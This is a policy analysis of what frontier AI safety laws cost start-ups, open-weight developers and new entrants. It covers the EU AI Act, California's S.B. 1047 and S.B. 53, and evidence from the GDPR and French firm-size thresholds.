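The start-up in the table has no legal duties, but its compliance costs under three of the regimes are a larger share of revenue than the leading laboratory's. These costs come through its customers and suppliers.

A bank that buys AI software from both a covered developer and an exempt start-up may want the same documents from each. Its lawyers can ask for a safety policy, a model report and a promise to report incidents within 72 hours, and the start-up has to agree if it wants the contract. If the start-up has ten such customers and spends 20 hours on each one's questionnaire, the work costs $30,000 a year at $150 an hour. If it can reuse most of its first set of answers and needs only five hours for each later customer, the cost falls to about $10,000. Under a safety-case regime, customers might also expect a test report on the start-up's modified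 version of the model, which would take 400 hours and cost $60,000.

These hours are invented, and published measurements of such demands are hard to find. Some of the work would exist even without an AI law, since large companies already send security questionnaires to their software suppliers. An assessor could get a rough figure by asking a dozen start-ups for the AI clauses in their recent contracts and checking which clauses copy the wording of a statute.

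Suppliers can pass on costs too. Suppose the start-up spends $3 million a year on access to a leading laboratory's model, and the laboratory raises its price by the same percentage that a mandatory classifier adds to its computing costs. With a 1% overhead, the start-up pays $30,000 more. If a rule required the older design, with its 23.7% overhead, the start-up would pay $711,000 more, or 7% of its revenue. A badly drafted prescriptive rule could therefore hurt an exempt company more than a transparency law hurts a covered one. The start-up could avoid the increase by switching suppliers, unless every supplier had to follow the same rule.

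When officials delay a model's release by 45 days, every start-up that builds on it has to wait, so none gains an advantage over the others. The delay does more harm to a start-up that competes with the laboratory's own products, if the laboratory can use the model internally in the meantime.

Regulation can also save exempt companies money. A start-up that receives proper documentation from its supplier can pass it on to customers instead of testing everything itself. The EU's lower tier is partly meant to make this possible. The saving could easily exceed $30,000 for a company with many customers, in which case a transparency law would indirectly save the company money on balance.

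### Small companies that signed the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, so its list of signatories gives a little evidence of what small companies will accept. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, including smaller providers such as Aleph Alpha, Pleias, LINAGORA, Dweve, Open Hippo and Black Forest Labs. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

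The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, so most small signatories have taken on only the documentation and copyright commitments. Aleph Alpha planned to endorse only those two chapters because it had moved away from building frontier models, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*. Signing the code therefore doesn't show that these companies find frontier regulation cheap.

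The underlying duties come from the AI Act and apply to providers whether or not they sign the Code of Practice. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories streamlined compliance and more predictable enforcement. Signing therefore suggests that a company finds the Code cheaper than working out its own way to comply. Appealing to customers is another motive. In *A Signature and a Stance*, Aleph Alpha describes transparency as central to how it builds trust with customers and partners, and notes that it helped draft the Code.

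Eight of the 28 names on an earlier version of the European Commission's list no longer appear, including the small companies Lawise, Accexible and Virtuo Turing. Cost may be the reason, but a company might equally have realised that it doesn't provide a general-purpose model and had no need to sign. Meta could afford the work more easily than any of them but refused from the start on the ground that the Code restricts innovation, so whether a company signs is evidently a poor guide to whether it can afford to comply.

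## Assessing the burden on open-weight models and open-source projects

Burden share is a poor guide to how a law affects the developer of an open-weight model, because the developer cannot meet some duties however much it spends. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall the model, see how anyone uses it or take responsibility for every modified copy. When the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic could withdraw them because customers reached them only through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. An open-weight developer could not have withdrawn weights that people had already downloaded.

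A duty that developers cannot meet while releasing open weights still imposes a burden, which is what people lose when a developer gives up open release. Suppose a law requires developers to monitor use, and a company responds by offering its model only through a paid service. In this invented example, monitoring costs the company $1 million a year. If 1,000 start-ups had been using the free weights and each now pays an extra $50,000 a year for access, together they lose $50 million a year. Much of that is a transfer to the company, so an assessor should not count all of it as a loss to society. But the company's burden share includes only the $1 million.

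### Which duties an open developer can meet

| Duty | Can an open-weight developer meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and model report | Yes | The work is the same as for a closed model |
| Undergo an audit of its procedures | Yes | The auditor examines the company, not the users |
| Test before release | Yes, at a higher cost | Tests have to cover modified versions |
| Protect weights from theft | Yes, until release | Afterwards there is nothing left to steal |
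| Report incidents | Only if the duty is adapted | The developer depends on other people to tell it |
| Screen requests with a classifier | Only on its own service | Anyone running a downloaded copy can remove the classifier |
| Monitor use continuously | No | Downloaded copies send nothing back |
| Shut down or recall the model | No | Other people control the copies |

Open-weight models cost more to test because very little fine-tuning can change a model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee compared leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one fine-tuning token for every 65 million training tokens. A developer planning an open release therefore has to test what the model can do after someone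 has removed its safeguards. If the developer tests five fine-tuned versions, and each costs a fifth as much to test as the original, its evaluation bill doubles.

A safety case can become impossible for open-weight models as they improve. Developers of both open and closed models can make an inability argument, which is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, provided their tests covered fine-tuned versions. Once a model can cause one, an open developer can't argue that its safeguards will hold, so a law that requires a safety case in effect limits how capable an open-weight model may be.

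Incident reporting is easier to adapt to open models. If the deadline runs from the day the developer learns of an incident, a developer that can't see misuse doesn't break the law by missing it. The EU's Code of Practice suggests looking for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, which open developers can do as well as closed ones. Open developers will still report fewer incidents, and officials should not take that as evidence that open models are safer.

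When a developer can't shut down a copy of its open model, the company hosting that copy sometimes can. S.B. 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. A cloud company could have used that ability to stop a dangerous copy, though not one running on someone's own hardware.

### How S.B. 1047's wording changed

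The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed the March 2024 version of the bill, under which developers had to certify, before training, that they could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Developers that couldn't certify this had to build in a "kill switch". Legislators then rewrote the provisions that worried open developers most.

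| Version | What the developer had to be able to shut down | Who answered for a fine-tuned copy | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2024 | Copies and derivatives on computers held by the developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some standard licences | The original developer, unless fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute | Reasonable assurance |
| Committee amendments, June | Training, covered models, and derivatives the developer controlled | The original developer, unless fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Reasonable assurance |
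| As passed, August | Training, and the covered models and derivatives the developer controlled | The original developer, unless fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost over $10 million | Reasonable care |

State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) replied in August that, under the bill's wording, only derivatives had to be under the developer's control, and the duty covered every "covered model" whether the developer controlled it or not.

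a16z had a point about the bill's text at that time, but Wiener's reading was probably better. The bill defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the shutdown duty would not have applied to a downloaded copy, because the developer did not control it. A company deciding whether to release a $100 million model would still have wanted more certainty. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), added the words "controlled by a developer", so any estimate of the final bill's burden that includes a shutdown duty for downloaded models is wrong.

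The bill's definition of a developer included only people who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the compute threshold, so a16z was mistaken when it wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The bill made the original developer responsible for smaller modifications.

The more serious difficulty for open release was guaranteeing a model's safety after other people had modified it. The Assembly committee itself doubted that a developer could do this if someone else had fine-tuned the model with almost a third of the original compute. In *Politicians can’t change math*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) argued more generally that nobody can guarantee a released model won't cause harm, because other people can change it.

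The August amendments partly addressed this. Calvin, writing on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that "reasonable care" means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A developer can meet that standard without guaranteeing anything, so Howard's argument has much less force against the final bill. The amendments also limited the original developer's responsibility to harms that its model caused or materially enabled. If a criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch, the developer was not responsible.

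The $10 million floor protected people who fine-tune models. Read literally, however, the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a copy stripped of its safeguards for $1,000 would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, because the bill separately required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

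Even after the amendments, the bill prohibited a release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, either from the model itself or from a derivative. Under that rule, one company might have lawfully sold access to a model through a service with good classifiers, while another could not lawfully have published the weights of an identical model. Supporters could defend this as the purpose of the bill, since a dangerous model is more dangerous when nobody can withdraw it. It is still a burden on open-weight release, but only for models dangerous enough to fail the test.

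Open release would also have made the yearly statement of compliance a permanent obligation, because it was due for as long as a model remained available for public use. If each statement cost a hypothetical $100,000, a developer would spend $200,000 on a closed model that it retired after two years and $1 million on an open model that people were still downloading after ten.

### Objections and the veto

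Opponents mainly predicted that large companies would stop publishing weights. Representative Zoe Lofgren argued in a letter posted by the House Science Committee Democrats that small companies have access to advanced models only because bigger ones release them, and that liability for downstream misuse would end those releases. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* names Meta as the company opponents had in mind. By this argument, the bill would have hurt even start-ups below its thresholds by cutting off their supply of free models.

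Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 8 that they supported the aim of responsible development but wanted changes to keep the bill from harming the open-source community. Amendments followed a week later, but after the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still asked the governor to consider the serious harm the bill might do to open source.

These organisations know open-source development well, but several opponents also had money at stake. By its own account, a16z had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, including open-source ones, and it has since spent heavily on AI politics. The trade group Chamber of Progress made almost the opposite complaint, which the Assembly committee printed. The group thought the bill was too lenient on models built on existing ones and would therefore entrench the incumbents whose models everyone else built on.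 Because the bill never took effect, nobody can check either prediction against what companies did.

Governor Newsom's message vetoing S.B. 1047 never mentions open source, so it doesn't settle how much the bill would have burdened open projects. Newsom (2024) objects that the bill regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. A law that met this objection by regulating models based on actual danger could even be bad for open projects, because it could cover small open-weight models that S.B. 1047 would not have.

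### What S.B. 53 asks of open developers

S.B. 53 does not exempt open-weight models and has little need to. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers the requirement for a model report. A large open developer must also publish and follow a framework, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, all of which it can do. The security part of the framework concerns unreleased weights, and the deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators dropped the shutdown mandate, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

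Summaries of the law need checking against the enacted text, especially on three points that affect open developers:

- Explanations written while the bill was pending often give the old revenue threshold of $100 million instead of the enacted $500 million. An open-weight company with $300 million in revenue would have had to publish a framework under the pending bill but has no such duty under the law.
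- The Future of Privacy Forum has the right threshold, but describes summaries of catastrophic risk assessments as part of every frontier developer's report. The enacted text requires them only from large frontier developers.
- The Forum also explains that a model's compute includes later fine-tuning. A reader could infer that a volunteer who fine-tunes a 10^26 FLOP model becomes a frontier developer. As in New York, that is wrong, because only the person's own computing counts.

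Open developers cannot keep their models out of a state, as closed developers can. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, point out that if a developer forbade the use of its model in New York, users would easily get around the ban. They conclude that every open-source developer would have to comply with proposals such as the original RAISE Act, but the Act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Their point does hold for open developers above a law's thresholds, which have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

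### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts open-source developers in its lower tier from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The Future Society puts the cost of documentation at €20,000 to €30,000 per model, so the exemption could matter to a volunteer project but is trivial for Meta.

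To qualify, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. Many open-weight models don't meet this test. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open source if it prohibits commercial use or requires companies with very many users to ask permission. Meta's Llama licences have required such permission. Charging for access to the model also disqualifies it.

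A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, so the developer of an open model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the same upper-tier duties as the developer of a closed one. The Code of Practice sensibly ends its security commitments for a model once the developer has published the weights. It can't make a similar adjustment for risk mitigation. A developer that finds an unacceptable risk after publication can warn people and publish a safer version, but the old one remains in use.

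The guidelines also set out when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, with duties of their own. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would become a provider after using about 1.3 × 10^25. If 10^25 FLOP costs $4.4 million in 2026, as in the central case for falling compute prices, that much compute would cost $5.6 million, more than almost any volunteer will spend.

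The thresholds fall sharply when the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $1.5 million. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $15,000. A small company could spend that in a week of experiments and become a provider because the original developer didn't disclose its training compute. Its duties in the lower tier would concern only the modification, so compliance should cost little, but the company might not realise it had any duties.

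### Three kinds of open project

The phrase "open source" covers organisations with vastly different finances. If they are treated as one group, opponents of a law can present a rule meant for Meta as a threat to hobbyists, and supporters can overlook open developers with very little money.

| Project | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large company releasing weights | Upper tier if it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and earns over $500 million | Small relief below 10^25 FLOP if the licence qualifies; full upper tier above |
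| Non-profit or university laboratory | Nothing below 10^26 FLOP; lighter tier above, except academic research at universities in New York | Usually a copyright policy and training-data summary at most |
| Volunteers who fine-tune | Nothing | Nothing unless they pass the modification threshold |

A non-profit can easily enter the EU's lower tier. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens needs

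6 × (32 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 12 times the EU's lower threshold but only about 1% of the American one. A university might also be exempt from the EU duties, because the Act applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. It is not entirely clear how far this condition covers free releases by research groups, and a laboratory with an industrial sponsor would need legal advice.

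A volunteer is much further from any threshold. Fine-tuning that same model on 200,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, around ten million times less than the EU's one-third test. Current frontier laws therefore don't regulate hobbyists, though they could affect them indirectly if hobbyists lose a free model to build on.

Among federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act's audit duty would reach only very large spenders, but Senator Warner's July bill, which defines frontier models by what they can do, could cover a non-profit with one very capable model. Handing over the weights 21 days early would cost such a laboratory little. The minimum fine for missing that deadline, $100,000 for each day the model stays available, is more worrying. A closed developer can stop the fine by switching the model off, but if "available" includes copies on other people's servers, an open developer could owe $36.5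 million a year with no way to stop it.

### Would rules push users towards Chinese models?

Investors often add a geopolitical argument. In its August 2024 letter, a16z wrote that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with the best American models, and called it the worst time to introduce new burdens. For open weights, the argument is that American companies respond to regulation by closing or delaying their models, so users who want models they can run themselves download Chinese ones instead. American law then has less influence over the models people use, and safety may get worse. The safety concern is plausible, because the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in tests that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than American ones.

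The prediction about Chinese progress was right. By 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies. But American frontier laws can't have caused this, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, less than four months after Newsom's veto, and the first state law, S.B. 53, took effect a year later. American companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best models closed, such as charging for access and making it harder for rivals to copy them.

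Some evidence suggests that regulation can make companies withhold models. The a16z letter cites announcements by Apple and Meta in 2024 that they would not offer certain AI models or features in the EU because of its rules. One of the news reports it cites attributes the withholding to the EU's competition law for large technology companies, which is unrelated to frontier safety. The announcements also don't show what European users did next, and the argument depends on those users choosing Chinese models rather than another American model or an older version of the same one.

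Enforcement gives the argument more support. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) pointed out that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based, so a Chinese company with Californian customers would have had the same legal obligations as Meta. But a company that only posts weights online, with no staff or assets in the state, could ignore a penalty that Meta would have to pay. If a law forbade the release of a dangerous open model, American developers would probably obey it and some foreign ones might not.

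The argument is therefore much stronger against a release ban or a shutdown duty than against the current state laws. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to keep it closed to avoid a model report, and the duty would apply even if it did. Good evidence of substitution would identify an American open release that a company cancelled or delayed because of a particular duty, and show which models its intended users adopted. Some rules could push users away from some Chinese models. Under the EU's guidelines, a European firm that knows a model's original training compute can modify the model far more heavily before becoming a provider. This gives the firm a reason to avoid developers, Chinese or American, that keep the figure secret.

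## Testing whether regulation keeps new competitors out

A compliance cost turns into a regulatory moat only if it changes who competes. An assessor can test for this by checking three conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. The rule applies to companies that could plausibly enter the market or take customers from incumbents.
2. The cost to those companies is material next to the cost of entry.
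3. They can't avoid the cost by growing under an exemption first, buying compliance from someone else, or entering a different market.

Plausible competitors include followers as well as companies trying to match the leaders. A follower sells a cheaper model, perhaps a year behind, but can still hold down incumbents' prices.

An investor's decision illustrates the second condition. A cost equal to 0.5% of a laboratory's budget changes the decision only if the expected profit was below 0.5% of the budget. Few people would fund a frontier laboratory on a margin that thin, but a cost of 20% of the budget could rule out many projects.

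### What it costs to reach the frontier

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data up to July 2026, the most expensive known training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. It attributed 47% to 67% of development cost to hardware and 29% to 49% to research staff, so an entrant has to compete for scarce researchers as well as chips. Getting good training data is another obstacle, and incumbents with many users already collect a lot of it.

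Staying at the frontier costs far more than one training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. A safety case might cost a newcomer $5.67 million a year, which is what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a little over an hour that quarter.

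New companies have entered anyway. xAI, founded in 2023, released Grok 3 less than two years later, and it trained two of the three models that Epoch AI was tracking above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026. Epoch AI points out that most research spending goes on exploration, so a follower that learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. Compliance costs therefore matter more for followers, because the same expense is a larger share of what they must spend to enter.

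### Applying the test to the four regimes

The next table uses two hypothetical developers from earlier sections. The frontier entrant has no revenue and spends $1.2 billion a year on research and development. The follower spends $60 million. We assume that the law has only a compute threshold, that both developers exceed it, and that neither has any compliance practices in place. The costs are based largely on the invented figures used earlier.

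| Regime | Yearly cost | Share of entrant's budget | Share of follower's budget | Ways to avoid or reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | $0.3 million | 0.02% | 0.5% | Automate the paperwork |
| Safety case | $5.7 million | 0.5% | 9.5% | Share evaluations, if reviewers are available |
| Licensing | $10.7 million, plus the wait | 0.9% | 18% | Get a fee waiver; nothing shortens the wait |
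| Prescriptive rules | $15 million | 1.2% | 25% | Buy safeguards, if the rule permits it |

By this test, transparency duties don't keep out even the follower. The current state laws are less of a barrier than they appear in the table, because their revenue threshold lets a newcomer grow before it takes on the most expensive duties.

Requiring a safety case could deter the follower but probably not the frontier entrant. A revenue threshold would remove most of the problem for the follower. The remaining danger is a shortage of reviewers, since a newcomer can't pay for a review if every qualified reviewer is working for an incumbent. The same shortage could keep newcomers from meeting a mandatory audit requirement.

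Licensing is the regime most likely to keep new competitors out, because its main burden is delay, which money doesn't solve. During a 45-day wait, the frontier entrant would spend about $148 million without being able to sell its model, while an incumbent could keep selling its existing ones. The entrant could launch abroad first, but it couldn't sell to American customers in the meantime. Exempting followers would preserve some competition, though incumbents would still have an advantage over anyone trying to catch up with them.

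Prescriptive rules are harder to classify in general. If the follower can use an open-weight classifier and a cloud provider's security, its cost falls from $15 million to about $5.5 million, or 9% of its budget. A rule that required a technique only the leading laboratories had mastered would remove that option, and could keep new competitors out for as long as the technique stayed scarce.

### Apps and websites after the GDPR

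The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and restricts how companies use personal data. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a study of its effects by Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. Using data on 4.1 million Google Play apps from 2016 to 2019, they found that about a third of available apps left the store around the time the law took effect, and that the entry of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

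The departures did little harm to competition, because the apps that left had on average only 3.3% of usage. The fall in entry matters more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so the missing apps would have included popular ones. Janßen and colleagues use a model of consumer demand to estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would eventually fall by 32%.

Both findings lack a control group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. The law could have affected those developers too, since it covers foreign firms that handle Europeans' data. But Google was also tightening its rules for apps in those years, and Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps over a similar period.

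The evidence on entry is better, because entry fell by about half on Apple's app store as well. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR therefore probably deterred some entry, although the 47.2% drop also includes the effect of anything else that slowed the app market at the time.

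Websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 websites during 2018. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15% and concentration among vendors had risen by 17%, because websites were more likely to keep the largest ones. Google and Facebook gained most in relative terms.

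By the end of 2018, both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but concentration in advertising was still 6.3% higher. The advantage for large vendors may have been mostly temporary. But regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may instead have stopped worrying about the law.

Later work suggests that some effects lasted. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compared EU publishers with a control group over 32 months. Tracking grew in both groups, but less among the EU publishers, which ended up with 14.79% fewer trackers than they would have had without the GDPR. In a growing market, a measure can therefore return to its old level even if the regulation still has an effect.

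Small websites also lost a larger share of their visits than large ones. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) studied 6,387 websites and estimated that after 18 months the smallest tenth had lost 21.49% of their weekly visits because of the law, compared with 9.04% for the largest tenth. About a quarter of all the websites gained visits.

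### What the GDPR can tell us about frontier AI

The GDPR applied to almost anyone with an app or website that handled Europeans' data, including hobbyists. If an app cost $10,000 to build, a $2,000 legal bill would add 20% to the cost of entry. For the frontier entrant in the table, transparency duties add 0.02%. Even a perfectly measured fall in app entry would therefore be very weak evidence of how many frontier laboratories a transparency law might deter.

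The findings on traffic losses are also hard to apply to frontier AI. Miller, Skiera and Schmitt think limits on data-driven advertising, which made it harder to attract users, and greater awareness of privacy explain the losses better than the inconvenience of consent notices does. Frontier AI laws don't restrict how a developer finds its customers.

The behaviour of websites towards their vendors is more relevant. A large vendor gained when its customers became nervous, regardless of its own compliance costs. Businesses choosing an AI supplier could react the same way, but they have less reason to. A website is responsible for the personal data it shares with a vendor, whereas a bank that uses an AI model isn't liable under the state laws for the developer's safety framework.

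The app study also shows why counting only the entrants that a rule deters can be misleading. Nobody could reliably predict which apps would succeed, so a fall in entry removed future successes along with failures. Frontier AI has far fewer entrants, and losing one could matter a great deal if it would have become the next major competitor.

### French firms below 50 employees

A size threshold protects small firms but gives them a reason to stay small. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees has had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees, followed by a sharp drop at 50.

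They estimate that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Small firms benefit most. If wages can adjust freely in the model, small firms' profits rise by about 7%, because the duties on larger firms reduce demand for workers and push down wages. Large firms' profits fall by more than 1%. The duties therefore put the largest firms at a disadvantage, although the threshold also discourages productive small firms from growing into serious rivals.

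Some firms that reported 49 employees had more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated firm sizes from payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms under-reporting their size rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Works councils also became much more common once a firm's declared size passed 49, which suggests that firms were using false figures to avoid the duties. Garicano and colleagues had estimated similar costs using payroll data, because their estimate depends mainly on the number of larger firms, not on the spike. But if many firms above the threshold avoid the duties, that estimate doesn't measure the cost of full compliance.

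The threshold may also affect firms before they reach it. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found a sharp fall in the share of innovative firms just below 50 employees. Those firms also increased innovation less when demand grew in their export markets. Using a model, they estimated the loss at 5.7% of total innovation, although the effect was confined to incremental patents. Firms seem to have thought that crossing the threshold was worth the cost only for a breakthrough.

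An AI company has much less reason to keep its revenue just below the $500 million threshold. Suppose that crossing it adds $6 million a year in audit, paperwork and state fees, and that the company keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue as gross profit. A company that expects to earn $505 million might delay a few sales to stay under it, but one that expects $750 million would have to give up about $125 million in gross profit to save $6 million. The French burden also grows with a firm's payroll, whereas most of the upper-tier costs are fixed.

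The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer could stop a run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and lose very little capability. It might also choose a counting method that lowers its total, since outsiders can't check the figure, much as French unions and employees had trouble establishing a firm's legal size. Such avoidance would harm safety oversight, but it would also weaken any protection the rule gives incumbents, because the developer could still compete with a nearly identical model.

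### Regulation that helped newcomers

A rule can create demand for new services. Websites' use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled after the GDPR, even as their use of every other type of vendor fell, according to Johnson and colleagues. The law expanded this market while making a neighbouring one more concentrated. Some of the vendors that gained may have been established companies, so the growth doesn't directly measure new entry.

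British open banking is a clearer attempt to help new competitors. In 2017, the competition authority ordered the nine largest current-account providers to let customers share their account data securely with other companies. Newcomers could then offer budgeting and payment services without persuading each bank to cooperate. By 2024, open banking had more than ten million users, although some used services from the banks themselves.

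Frontier AI laws resemble the privacy case more closely. Illinois's audit requirement should create work for new auditing firms, but no state law orders incumbents to share data, chips or models with competitors. A newcomer could still benefit if standard safety reports let customers compare it with better-known developers. Aleph Alpha believes that transparency wins customers' trust, but this supports the idea only weakly because the company is describing its own strategy.

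### Thresholds that tighten over time

Critics can accept that today's laws exclude almost nobody and still worry about their future effects, because a fixed compute threshold will cover smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. The state laws limit the burden on those developers by keeping them in the lighter tier. The lighter duties would cost the follower $36,000 a year, or 0.06% of its $60 million budget.

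So far, legislators have mostly changed thresholds in small developers' favour. For example, California raised the revenue threshold in S.B. 53, and New York later copied it. This record is short, and a serious accident could quickly reverse the trend.

Reason Foundation warns that the patchwork of state laws would become harder to comply with if five or ten more states adopted their own definitions. Under the earlier assumption of 110 extra hours per state at $150 an hour, ten more states with similar laws would add $165,000 a year, or about 0.3% of the follower's budget. The total would be much higher if each state required a different framework or its own audit.

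A more serious risk is that the duties themselves will get heavier, as a California agency has already recommended. Miller and colleagues found that the loss of website traffic under the GDPR doubled from about 5% after three months to 10% after 18 months, and kept growing as regulators began to enforce the law. An assessor who finds no barrier to new competitors in a law's first year should therefore repeat the test when duties or enforcement change.

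### Investors who expect stricter rules

Investors in a start-up care about the rules it will face in five years as well as today's. Suppose they see a 50% chance of a licensing regime that would cost the company $10.7 million a year for five years, starting in 2029. Discounted at 20% a year, the expected cost is about $11 million at the end of 2026. That is 11% of the value of a $100 million start-up but about 0.6% of the value of a $2 billion laboratory.

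There is good evidence from other fields that expected regulation affects business decisions. App entry began to fall before the GDPR took effect, which is consistent with developers planning for it. Johnson and colleagues also cite research finding that the GDPR coincided with lower venture investment in EU technology firms. In France, weak innovation among firms with just under 50 employees suggests that managers plan around duties they don't yet have.

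Individual deals are at best rough evidence of whether regulation deters investment in new frontier AI companies. Reflection AI, a start-up that planned to build open-weight frontier models, announced a $2 billion funding round in October 2025, less than two weeks after Newsom signed S.B. 53. The law evidently didn't deter those investors, but they had probably agreed on most of the terms before the signing, and a successful round provides no evidence about companies that failed to raise money. Investment memos would be more informative, particularly if they included an estimate of regulatory risk or listed it as the reason for rejecting a company.

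This argument is much stronger against licensing than against disclosure. An investor who expected ten years of disclosure duties costing $300,000 a year would lower a company's valuation by less than $3 million. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by committing to thresholds in advance or giving growing companies time to comply.

### Trusted suppliers

Large customers might treat regulatory status as a mark of quality. A cautious purchasing department could use New York's or Illinois's register of large frontier developers as a list of approved suppliers. Small developers would be missing from it because the law exempts them, not because their models are unsafe, and they could lose sales as a result.

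The closest measured parallel is the decision by some websites to keep Google and Facebook as vendors after the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues suggest that businesses may prefer large vendors for their better products or for their better compliance, which reduces legal risk. Their data don't show how much each reason mattered. The same problem would arise with AI, since a bank might choose a leading laboratory for its better model rather than its compliance.

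A small developer could pay for a voluntary audit to reassure customers. At the low estimate of $0.92 million, the audit would cost a start-up with $30 million in sales 3% of its revenue, and one good contract might cover that. Government agencies could help by accepting equivalent evidence from exempt companies instead of requiring suppliers to be on the state's list. A federal licence or classified testing programme would be harder to replace, because a newcomer couldn't buy an equivalent privately.

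### Signs of a moat under the current laws

The number of frontier developers could fall because of the cost of computing alone. To attribute a decline to the law, an assessor needs to find changes that appear at the law's thresholds or on the dates when its duties begin.

| Possible sign of a moat | Where to look | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer new developers above 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's database; New York and Illinois registers | Rising compute costs |
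| Many models just below 10^26 FLOP | Developers' own compute records | More efficient training |
| Start-ups selling themselves as they approach $500 million in revenue | Merger documents; interviews with founders | A generous offer |
| Worse funding terms for companies nearing the upper tier | Investment memos; funding data | Weak products or a market downturn |
| Contracts that require a state filing or audit | Government tenders; corporate questionnaires | Ordinary caution by buyers |
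| Higher audit fees or longer waits for newcomers | Audit contracts in Illinois from 2028 | Poor records that take longer to audit |

Each source has gaps. Epoch AI can't count undisclosed models, so an apparent fall in entry might only mean that companies were disclosing less. The state registers cover only the upper tier. Developers should be counted separately from models, because an incumbent that releases ten models is still one competitor.

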